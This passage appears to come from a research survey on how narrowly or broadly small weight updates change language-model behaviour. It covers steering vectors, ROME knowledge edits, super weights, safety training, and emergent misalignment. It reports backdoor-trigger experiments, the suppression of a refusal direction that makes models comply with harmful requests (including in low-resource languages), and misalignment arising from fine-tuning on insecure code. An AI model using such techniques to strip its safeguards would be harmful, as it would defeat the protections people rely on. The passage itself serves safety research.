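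Cosine similarity ignores vector length, and its absolute value also ignores sign, so the adapter could still have pushed harder on some tokens than on others. To test this, the researchers replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector of average strength. On the functions task, the vector matched the adapter when applied in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalized less well. Some of the adapter's effect therefore seems to have depended on the input.

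They then trained steering vectors from scratch instead of extracting them from adapters. On the three tasks without a backdoor, these vectors did at least as well as the adapters on the tests of far generalization. So training a single fixed vector on choices between options was enough to make the model describe its own attitude to risk.

For functions and locations, however, the researchers added the vector only at the codename's tokens, so they themselves restricted its effect to prompts containing the codename. Within those prompts, the vector made the model treat "City 12345" as a particular city in many kinds of question. In the risk task, they added the vector at the last token before the answer, whatever the prompt was about.

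Wang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already represents concepts such as risk, and that many of its internal processes use these representations. Pushing the model toward one of these concepts would then change its behavior wherever those processes run. As evidence, they compared the vector extracted from a safety-trained adapter with the model's vocabulary. Many of the closest words meant "cautious", "lowering" or "reduction", in English, Chinese, Russian and other languages.

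The evidence is weaker for the other tasks. The vector for Tokyo had no recognizable relation to the city. For the functions, training from different random starting points gave vectors that barely resembled each other or the difference between the activations for the codename and for the real function. Many different directions can apparently produce the same far generalization, so it is unclear whether training finds a concept the model already had or produces the same answers in some other way.

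A larger update did not generalize further. On the risk task, an adapter on one well-chosen layer did as well as adapters on all layers. On the functions and locations tasks, adapters on all layers showed almost no far generalization, while an adapter on a single layer showed some. Wang and colleagues think the smaller update was less prone to overfitting its training data.

#### Conditional behavior from an unconditional vector

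With a trained steering vector, the model performed the backdoor task almost perfectly on new examples of the kind used in training, even though the researchers added the same vector to the last token every time. This task should be the hardest for a constant vector, because the model has to behave differently with and without the trigger.

Attention could explain this. Through attention, a token gathers information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to those whose "key" vector matches its own "query" vector. If h is the last token's internal state, Q the matrix that turns states into queries, and kⱼ the key of an earlier token, then adding a steering vector v changes the match to

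(Q(h + v))·kⱼ = (Qh)·kⱼ + (Qv)·kⱼ

if we leave out normalization. The vector Qv is the same for every prompt, but the keys depend on the words in the prompt. If the trigger's key happens to align with Qv, the last token will attend more to the trigger whenever it is present. It can then pick up information from the trigger that favors the risky choice. Without the trigger, the same vector has little to act on.

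Wang and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for this account. When they restored the last token's original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working. A constant change to the activations at one layer can therefore produce narrow behavior, because later layers make its effect depend on whether the trigger is present.

However, the models failed the far test. Neither the adapters nor the steering vectors made them report having a backdoor, and with either one they scored below the untrained model. Because the adapters failed too, the experiment does not show whether far generalization of a conditional behavior needs more than a fixed vector.

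### Reasoning with one added vector per layer

In the risk task, training only had to shift a preference. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used RL on math problems to test whether adding a fixed vector at each layer is also enough to improve a model's mathematics. They froze all the original weights and trained only one steering vector per layer, which the model adds at the end of that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and internal states of 4,096 numbers, so this method trains 131,072 numbers.

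This update leaves every weight matrix unchanged, so the change to each matrix has rank zero and no nonzero entries. Yet the model adds the vectors for every input.

The researchers compared these vectors with full fine-tuning and rank-4 LoRA on two sets of math problems, the grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models trained on one set and tested on the other.

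| Model | Untrained | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors | Rank-4 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on GSM8K, tested on MATH** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 40.8 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 66.0 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 16.9 | 22.8 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| **Trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 72.5 |
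| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 82.6 | 76.4 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 52.1 | 45.2 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

When the test problems were harder than the training problems, steering vectors beat full fine-tuning in three of the four models. When the test problems were easier, steering vectors did slightly better in one model and worse in the other three, by up to 6.9 points. They also scored lower than full fine-tuning in several comparisons where the training and test problems came from the same set. Sinii and colleagues conclude that LoRA closes such gaps because the change it makes can vary with the input. LoRA did close the gap in most cases, but when Llama-3.1-8B was trained and tested on MATH, LoRA still scored 3.1 points below full fine-tuning, and steering vectors scored 5.3 points below.

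The size of the gains is less informative than it looks, because an answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box in a prescribed format. This rule probably explains why two of the untrained models scored around 1%, and learning to use the box would raise their scores on any set of problems. The researchers also tried few training settings, so better tuning might have helped the fully fine-tuned models. The comparison still shows that a constant push can produce much of the gain from RL on these tests.

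Sinii and colleagues take this as evidence that RL amplifies reasoning skills the model already has. They assume that a steering vector can strengthen existing features but cannot create new ones. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the vector at layer 17 was closest to words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one at layer 30 to connectives such as "because" and "therefore". These words would suit careful argument in any subject, but the experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show how the vectors affect answers in other subjects.

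### A rank-one adapter that stays within its domain

A push along one direction does not necessarily affect every subject. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on particular behaviors and then asked them to describe those behaviors. One model learned to make risky economic decisions, another to write insecure code, and two others to play a game in which they get the user to say a secret word. None of the training examples described the behavior.

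The researchers compared a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in one layer with a much larger adapter on all layers. The table shows the share of answers that accurately described the trained behavior.

| Trained behavior | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Larger adapter, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky decisions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Word game, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 |

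Bozoukov and colleagues report results for the single-layer adapter only at the layer where it worked best. Given that advantage, it matched the larger adapter on risk and code but did somewhat worse on the word game, which involves longer and more varied conversations. Steering vectors trained from scratch scored 1.00, 0.87, 0.66 and 0.61, so here too adding a constant vector reproduced the effect.

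They next checked whether the models had learned a general ability to describe themselves. They trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on risky decisions and one on insecure code, and the resulting directions were nearly perpendicular. Removing from the risk vectors any component they shared with the code vectors hardly changed the results. When the researchers applied vectors from one domain and asked about the other, only 10% to 22% of the answers counted as self-aware.

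This shows that the directions are specific to a domain, but it is weaker evidence of narrow generalization than it seems. A vector that makes a model prefer risky bets gives it no obvious reason to call its code insecure, and if the code is sound, that claim would be false. The study also doesn't report the untrained model's score on this test, so it is hard to tell whether scores of 0.10 to 0.22 reflect weak transfer or none.

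The simplest interpretation is that each vector represents a particular trait, such as a liking for risk, which affects both the model's choices and its answers about itself. This is broad generalization across formats, but not across subjects. How many subjects a direction affects depends on what it represents, and the direction that researchers have linked to emergent misalignment affects far more subjects.

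### Edits that respond to one subject

Knowledge editing provides the clearest examples of narrow rank-one updates. Its aim is to change one fact in a model without retraining it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which computes the vectors a and b instead of leaving them to training. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, for example, it takes three steps:

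1. Choose a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network and record the input to its second matrix at the last token of "Space Needle". Average this over 50 short random openings. The result, k*, serves as a key for the subject.
2. Search for an output vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that it turns k* into v* while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

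The third step has an exact solution,

W' = W + b·aᵀ, with a = C⁻¹k* and b = (v* − Wk*) / (a·k*)

where C = KKᵀ and the columns of K are keys recorded from ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the components that many inputs have in common and keeps what is distinctive about the subject. In the earlier example, let the keys be (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and let the first belong to the subject we want to edit. The formula then gives (0.05, 0.5, −0.5) after rounding, the smallest vector that pushes the first input and spares the second. (Two keys are too few for C to have an ordinary inverse, so this uses the pseudoinverse.) ROME therefore makes a narrow update by design.

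After editing, GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, preferred the new fact to the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it preferred the correct fact in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer on the same facts reduced that figure to 40.4%. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine but still wrongly described Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before.

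#### Facts without their consequences

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits carry over to such related facts. They counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. GPT-2 models edited with ROME correctly answered 26.5% of questions whose answers followed logically from the edit, and about 38% of questions that combined the edited fact with another one.

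These edits did affect answers to related questions, but often not in the way the new fact implied. Cohen and colleagues also asked about other facts about the same subject that the edit should not have changed, and the GPT-2 models got only 37.6% of them right. In a sample of failures from the whole benchmark, most answers had changed, but to something wrong or evasive.

The algebra explains this pattern, because the vector a responds to the subject's name, which is present whatever the question asks about the subject. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured the effect in a recent model, Qwen3.5-9B, and found that a ROME edit affected other questions about the edited subject much more than it affected questions about other subjects. After the edit, the model favored the newly inserted answer over the correct one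 in 67% of questions about a different property of the same subject, up from 6%. For questions about the same property of a different subject, the figure rose only from 14% to 18%.

An edit can also fail to take effect when a question is reworded. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the keys that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, computes for a subject in the original wording and in a rephrased question. The average cosine similarity of the two keys fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. A less similar key is likely to make a·x smaller and the push weaker. Consistent with this, edited facts were harder to recall from rephrased questions when the edit was in a later layer, even though every edit had rank one.

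The layer also matters for questions that need two facts. Suppose an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building. To say which country the tallest building is in, the model must first identify the Eiffel Tower and then look up its country, and it does the second step in later layers than the first. An edit in layer 5 gave 28.3% correct answers when the edited fact was the first step and 3.9% when it was the second. In layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%. A larger update that inserted the same fact into six layers raised the average over both kinds of question from 16.1% for the layer-5 edit to 31.6%, but the share of neighboring facts that the model still got right fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

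#### When edited facts are put to use

Other evaluations have found a similar gap between recalling an edited fact and using it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL, edited with ROME, answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly but only 12.5% of questions that need several steps, and calls the results "orphaned facts". Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested the much larger Qwen3-32B on changes such as a company's new chief executive. After ROME edits, it answered 90.3% of direct questions correctly, but only 3.0% of questions that depended on the new fact indirectly, when it had to answer without reasoning first.

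Gao and colleagues then taught the same model the same facts with a LoRA adapter. A copy of the model, given a short background story about each change, answered questions that required the new fact as an intermediate step. The adapted model learned to give the same answers without the story, and got 93.8% of the indirect questions right. Low rank therefore did not prevent the model from using the facts broadly. The comparison puts ROME at a disadvantage, because the researchers inserted all the facts together and ROME is a method for changing one fact at a time. Ordinary SFT on direct questions and answers reached 86.5%, so most of this generalization did not require training on multi-step questions.

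The way a model answers also affects how broad an edit appears. Earlier tests mostly asked models to complete a sentence immediately, whereas Ye and colleagues asked chat models questions as a user would and let them answer freely. After ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for factual accuracy on questions that needed several steps, compared with 6.4 before editing. Its answers were fully correct in 56.7% of cases and received the lowest score in 24.2%.

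In most of the correct answers, the model wrote out the first step and then the second. Once it has written that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower, it only has to recall which country the Eiffel Tower is in, and the edit has not changed that fact. A narrow update can thus have broad consequences because the model uses the edited fact in its ordinary reasoning. However, Gao and colleagues found that ROME-edited models struggled especially when prompted to reason step by step. The two studies differ in their models, their scoring and the number of facts edited at once, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

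The settings used to compute an edit can also change how many inputs it affects. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert many facts at once, usually searches for its new vectors with a learning rate of 0.5. Ye and colleagues found that this produces unnaturally large vectors, and that lowering the rate to 0.01 brings them back to a normal size. Lowering the rate also did more to keep the new answer from appearing in response to other questions than constraints that other researchers had designed for that purpose. Both versions fit the requested fact, so success on that fact does not determine what the model will do on other inputs.

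### One changed weight and every prompt

The same analysis applies to a sparse update. Changing the weight in row i and column j of a matrix by δ adds δ·xⱼ to the i-th entry of the layer's output. This is a rank-one update in which the vector a has a single nonzero entry. The change affects every input for which xⱼ is nonzero, and more strongly when xⱼ is larger in magnitude.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that changing a single weight can severely damage a language model. Setting one weight of Llama-7B to zero reduced its average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and made it write gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero reduced accuracy only to 69.2%. The researchers call such weights super weights and found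 between one and six in each model they list.

A super weight multiplies an activation that is already large and produces an extreme value, which the later layers carry forward almost unchanged. In Llama-7B, this value appears in the same place and at the same strength whatever the prompt, and removing the super weight shrinks it by 75%. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability, but without the super weight its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring only the extreme value recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in other ways.

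The extreme values appear at only a few tokens. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these are mainly the first token or delimiters such as punctuation, where the values act as a fixed bias for attention. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the extreme value in Llama-2 to a neuron that responds selectively to certain tokens, and its coordinates match those of the super weight that Yu and colleagues found in the 7-billion-parameter model. A component active at few tokens can still affect every prompt, because every prompt has a first token and later tokens attend to it.

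*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* confirms the collapse in the two OLMo models, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples.

Breaking a model on every input is much easier than teaching it something useful on every input, so the same study also trained small sets of weights in OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions. Training only the 4,096 highest-ranked "super weights" reduced accuracy from 60.7% to 26.3%, which is about chance. Most of these must be just large weights, since Yu and colleagues found only two super weights in this model. An equally sparse update to 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, though in a single run.

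## Whether behavior that is easy to remove also has narrow reach

A small update can affect nearly every input or only a few, so its size alone cannot show that a behavior is narrow. A better argument for narrowness starts from how easily people can undo safety training. The argument is that this training leaves a model's harmful abilities intact and adds a shallow mechanism that refuses only requests resembling the harmful ones in the training data. This mechanism would be easy to remove because the abilities it blocks still work, and it would have narrow reach because no training set covers all the ways of asking for harm.

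### Evidence for a thin gate

The first support for the idea that abilities survive fine-tuning came from toy models. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, called what fine-tuning adds a "wrapper". They pretrained small transformers to count how often letters such as a, b and c occur in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could succeed by counting a and adding one. Models that had seldom counted b in pretraining seem to have learned this shortcut. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from these models restored their ability to count a and impaired the new behavior.

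The researchers also trained small models to write simple stories, then fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. One method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the share rose to 56%. A model pretrained without twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% in the same number of steps, so the fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of its ability to write them. None of these models had any safety training, so applying the result to refusal was an extrapolation.

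Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a behavior closer to safety. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an early model with 24 layers, prefer inoffensive text to toxic text. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, although its weights changed very little. The vectors in the feed-forward layers that promote toxic words barely changed. The model activated them less because many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted its internal states away from the region that triggers them. A small intervention brought the toxicity score back up to 0.458.

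Lee and colleagues point out that this change was spread over many layers, whereas the wrapper in the toy models was confined to a small part of the network. They suspect the difference arises because methods like DPO penalize moving far from the original model. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later examined four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the lower activity of a few toxic neurons only partly explains the drop in toxicity.

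Qi and colleagues traced refusal to the first few tokens of the answer rather than to a part of the network. They compared the safety-trained and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. They measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at every token of the answer and found that it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts the rest of it much as the base model would. RL can produce this pattern because a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the later parts of a harmful answer, so the reward never penalizes them.

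Later work suggests that safety training does not have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of DPO that suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and still 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognizing harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, though they appear mainly at the special tokens that mark the assistant's turn.

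The gate account is also incomplete, since Orgad and colleagues found signs that safety training reorganizes the weights behind harmful answers. But on the whole, these studies make a good case that harmful abilities survive safety training and that a small change can bring them back.

### Robustness and reach

None of this shows how many kinds of harmful request the gate stops. Testing reach means keeping the model fixed and varying the requests. Testing robustness means keeping the requests fixed and varying the model:

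reach(θ) = share of a wide range of harmful requests that a model with weights θ refuses

robustness(θ) = size of the smallest change δ for which reach(θ + δ) is close to zero

Under these definitions, a model with low robustness can still have broad reach. In the first-token example, a change confined to the opening of an answer can affect the response to any request, because every answer has a first token. The model is weak in one kind of situation, when an attacker supplies a harmful opening, but we can't infer from this whether it refuses ordinary requests about fraud as reliably as those about weapons.

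Broad behavior may be easier to remove than narrow behavior. Suppose a model refuses by adding the same vector to its internal state whenever it detects harm. Refusals on every subject depend on that vector, so suppressing it ends them all. Now suppose another model has memorized refusals to 1,000 particular requests, using different weights for each. It refuses almost nothing else, yet no single component supports all 1,000 refusals. Further fine-tuning might undo both models quickly, since robustness to fine-tuning depends on the whole network. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights that ranked highest for safety, for instance, fine-tuning still removed most refusals.

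The toy counting models provide some evidence that behavior can be easy to remove and still have broad reach, since the models that generalized more broadly also reverted faster. Models that had often counted b in pretraining learned to count b correctly even in strings without the "one more b than a" pattern, provided that some of the fine-tuning data had also broken the pattern. Models with little practice at counting b depended on the pattern as a shortcut. When Jain and colleagues retrained the models to count a, those with more practice at counting b recovered the skill in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little practice took about 3,000.

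This comparison is only suggestive, because it measures how fast the old skill returned, not how fast the new one disappeared. The models with broader reach had also already lost less of the old skill. The shortcut was both easy to remove and narrow, as the gate account predicts. But it was narrow because it always worked in the fine-tuning data and because there was a lack of earlier practice, not because few neurons were involved.

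In the toxicity experiment, Lee and colleagues built their training pairs from Wikipedia sentences, then tested the model on prompts from a different collection, chosen because they provoke toxic text. So here too, a change that was easy to reverse carried over to prompts quite unlike the training data.

### One direction behind many refusals

The best evidence on what refusals have in common comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It found that refusal in each model largely depends on a single direction in the internal activations. Suppressing this direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they had previously refused. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests, including, in one case, a request to list the benefits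 of yoga.

The test requests did not overlap with the ones used to find the direction, so its effect was not limited to a few memorized prompts. But the effect varied by model. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, given along with each model's default instructions, suppressing the direction bypassed refusal in 78% to 84% of cases for three Qwen models, but in only 4% to 23% for three Llama-2 models. Under those instructions, refusal in Llama-2 must also depend on something else.

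If refusals of very different requests depend on one direction, they share a mechanism, which makes a separate, narrow mechanism for each kind of harm unlikely. The result is weaker evidence about which requests trigger the shared mechanism. In the formula for a rank-one update, (a·x)b, the refusal direction corresponds to b. A model could have a single b that produces refusals on any subject, but an a that responds only to requests resembling the training data. To measure reach, researchers therefore have to test which requests the model refuses, as well as study what happens inside it when it refuses.

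#### Reach across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. They first measured how often models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4% of the requests in English, 57% in Yoruba and less than 8% in every other language. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% in English, 12% in Chinese, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba.

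They then tested whether a refusal direction found in one language works in others. The English, German, Chinese and Thai directions all did. Suppressing the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages where models had refused reliably. In Yoruba, suppressing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%, so its refusals there relied on much the same mechanism as in English.

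Refusal across languages is the clearest case in which how easily a behavior can be removed does not predict how widely it applies. The same intervention removes most of a model's refusals in both English and Yoruba, yet without it the model refuses nearly every harmful request in English and fewer than half in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model represents the requests. In English, the activations for harmful and harmless requests form well-separated groups. In several other languages the groups overlap more, so a harmful request produces a weaker signal to refuse.

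*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests and how well its activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The separation score is 1 when the two groups are perfectly distinct and about 0 when they overlap.

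| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Separation of harmful and harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Languages with lower separation have higher compliance, except that Tajik and Bashkir are reversed. Strengthening the English refusal direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions found in Bashkir and Tajik did not reliably control refusal in any of the four languages tested, including their own. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The direction carries over among languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably.

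The figures probably overstate how much usable harmful text the models wrote, because Ivanova counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, and a model with poor Tajik may just write a confused answer. The low rates in widely spoken languages may also reflect safety training in some of those languages rather than generalization. Still, refusal had narrow reach in the languages where the model was worst at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. These languages have little text available for pretraining. Neither study varied the size of the safety update, but a larger update seems unlikely to help by itself if the model barely distinguishes the requests.

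#### More than one direction

Several later studies found that a single direction does not fully account for refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions, and all the directions in these cones control refusal.

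In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for separate directions behind 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes, and others concerned requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a person. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet strengthening nearly any of them made the models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal. For example, one direction produced moral disapproval and another produced a reminder that the model is not human.

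Suppressing the directions showed larger differences between them. The table gives the share of refused harmful requests for which the model stopped refusing.

| Model | Directions from a single kind of refusal | Direction from all 11 kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% to 14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% to 39% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B | 1% to 74% | 87% |

Joad and colleagues take the success of the mixed direction as evidence that all the kinds of refusal share a core. When they broke the activations down into simpler features, they also found a small set that was active in many kinds of refusal and a long tail specific to one or a few. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from several collections, which may be why their direction worked so widely.

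In another test, Joad and colleagues found that suppressing a direction derived from safety requests removed most safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. This result is hard to reconcile with the low figures for single directions in the table.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar mixture of shared and specific parts in Gemma-2-9B. It compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are, and finds a separate direction for each. Steering changed the style of a refusal without stopping the model from refusing, but suppressing the features tied to one direction mainly reduced refusals of the corresponding kind. Refusal therefore has several components, but this does not make its reach narrow. The components that differ between subjects seem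 to affect mostly how the model refuses, and the shared core affects whether it refuses.

### Surface cues or a concept of harm

Even if many refusals pass through the same direction, safety training could still be narrow as well as easy to remove, because the shared mechanism may respond to the wrong thing. If refusal depends on alarming words or familiar phrasing, it will fail on any harmful request that lacks them. Researchers can test this by varying the harm in a request separately from its wording. A mechanism that responds to wording should miss plainly worded harmful requests and refuse harmless ones that sound alarming, whereas one that responds to harm should do neither.

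*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 120 requests of each type and a list of alarming words fixed in advance. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Request | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

The model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, so it cannot be responding only to those words. But because it refused all of them, the test could not detect a small effect of wording on harmful requests. Kwon so repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. That model refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. In both models, harm affected refusal much more than wording did.

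The comparison between harmless requests is less reliable because the alarming and plain ones came from different datasets and may have differed in other ways. Both models are also small, and the harmful requests came from a standard collection, so the test does not show how models handle harmful aims that a user states only indirectly. The results across languages partly address this limitation. A request in Korean or Arabic shares almost no words with its English original, yet models refuse many of both through the same direction. But translation preserves the subject of a request, so the model might be responding to sensitive subjects instead of harm.

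Other experiments show that safety training attaches refusal to irrelevant features. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harmful part of harmful training requests. For instance, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that had lost its refusals and trained it with SFT on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before this training and 71.4% afterwards.

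The model refused 70.6% of close paraphrases of the training requests, 64.3% of looser ones and 45.4% of those that dropped several details. We would expect this decline if refusal depended partly on resemblance to the training data. But even the rate for the loosest paraphrases was well above the 2.0% measured before training, and the rewording changed the requests' content as well as their phrasing.

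In these experiments, irrelevant cues made refusal too broad. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless examples to use alongside the harmful ones: a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, and a set of only 248 requests modeled on the harmless parts of the harmful training data.

| Model | Math problems refused | Database questions refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
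| Before safety training | 0% | 0.8% | 84.6% |
| Trained with general harmless examples | 95.8% | 99.1% | 0% |
| Trained with matched harmless examples | 1.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |

With the general examples, the model learned to refuse almost everything, including grade-school arithmetic. With the matched examples, it learned to tell most harmful requests from ordinary questions, though it still refused more than half of the harmless requests in two harder sets. The matched examples showed the model that legally borrowing a filing cabinet's contents is acceptable, so harm became the more useful cue for when to refuse.

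The wording of the answers in safety-training data also affects how often a model refuses by mistake. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits these answers into a stock refusal and an explanation of what is wrong with the request, and finds that the stock refusal contributes significantly to mistaken refusals. According to Joad and colleagues' summary, training on the explanations instead reduces these mistakes while preserving safety. Explanations may encourage the model to respond to the particular harm in a request because they have to refer to it, whereas a stock refusal is the same for every harmful request.

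## Experiments that change the size of the update and keep the data fixed

If small updates make behavior narrow, a smaller update trained on the same data should produce narrower behavior. Researchers have tested this mainly on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers never mentioned their security flaws or expressed harmful intent, yet the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, put the rate of harmful answers in that study at roughly 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

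Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports has the same effect. In an example from Orgad and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice responded to "Hey I feel bored" by suggesting street racing on deserted roads at night. In the standard test, a model answers eight open-ended questions many times. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment.

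Using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *An Emergent Mirage* that a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. This result alone refutes the general rule that small updates act narrowly, but it doesn't show whether a larger update would have spread the misbehavior more or less widely.

### Insecure code at different ranks

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code with LoRA adapters of four different ranks. They collected 800 answers to the standard questions at each rank.

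| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

The smallest update produced the broadest misbehavior, the opposite of what we would expect if small updates generalized narrowly. Models trained at higher ranks answered in code more often, which left fewer chances to say something harmful. But the prose column shows that misalignment also fell among the answers they wrote in prose, so the shift to code alone doesn't explain the drop.

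Full fine-tuning continued the trend. In a separate comparison across four random seeds, 3.41% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.34% after full fine-tuning. In the pretrained model without instruction training, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on secure answers to the same coding requests. Insecure code produced clearly more misalignment than secure code with LoRA, but the two were indistinguishable with full fine-tuning.

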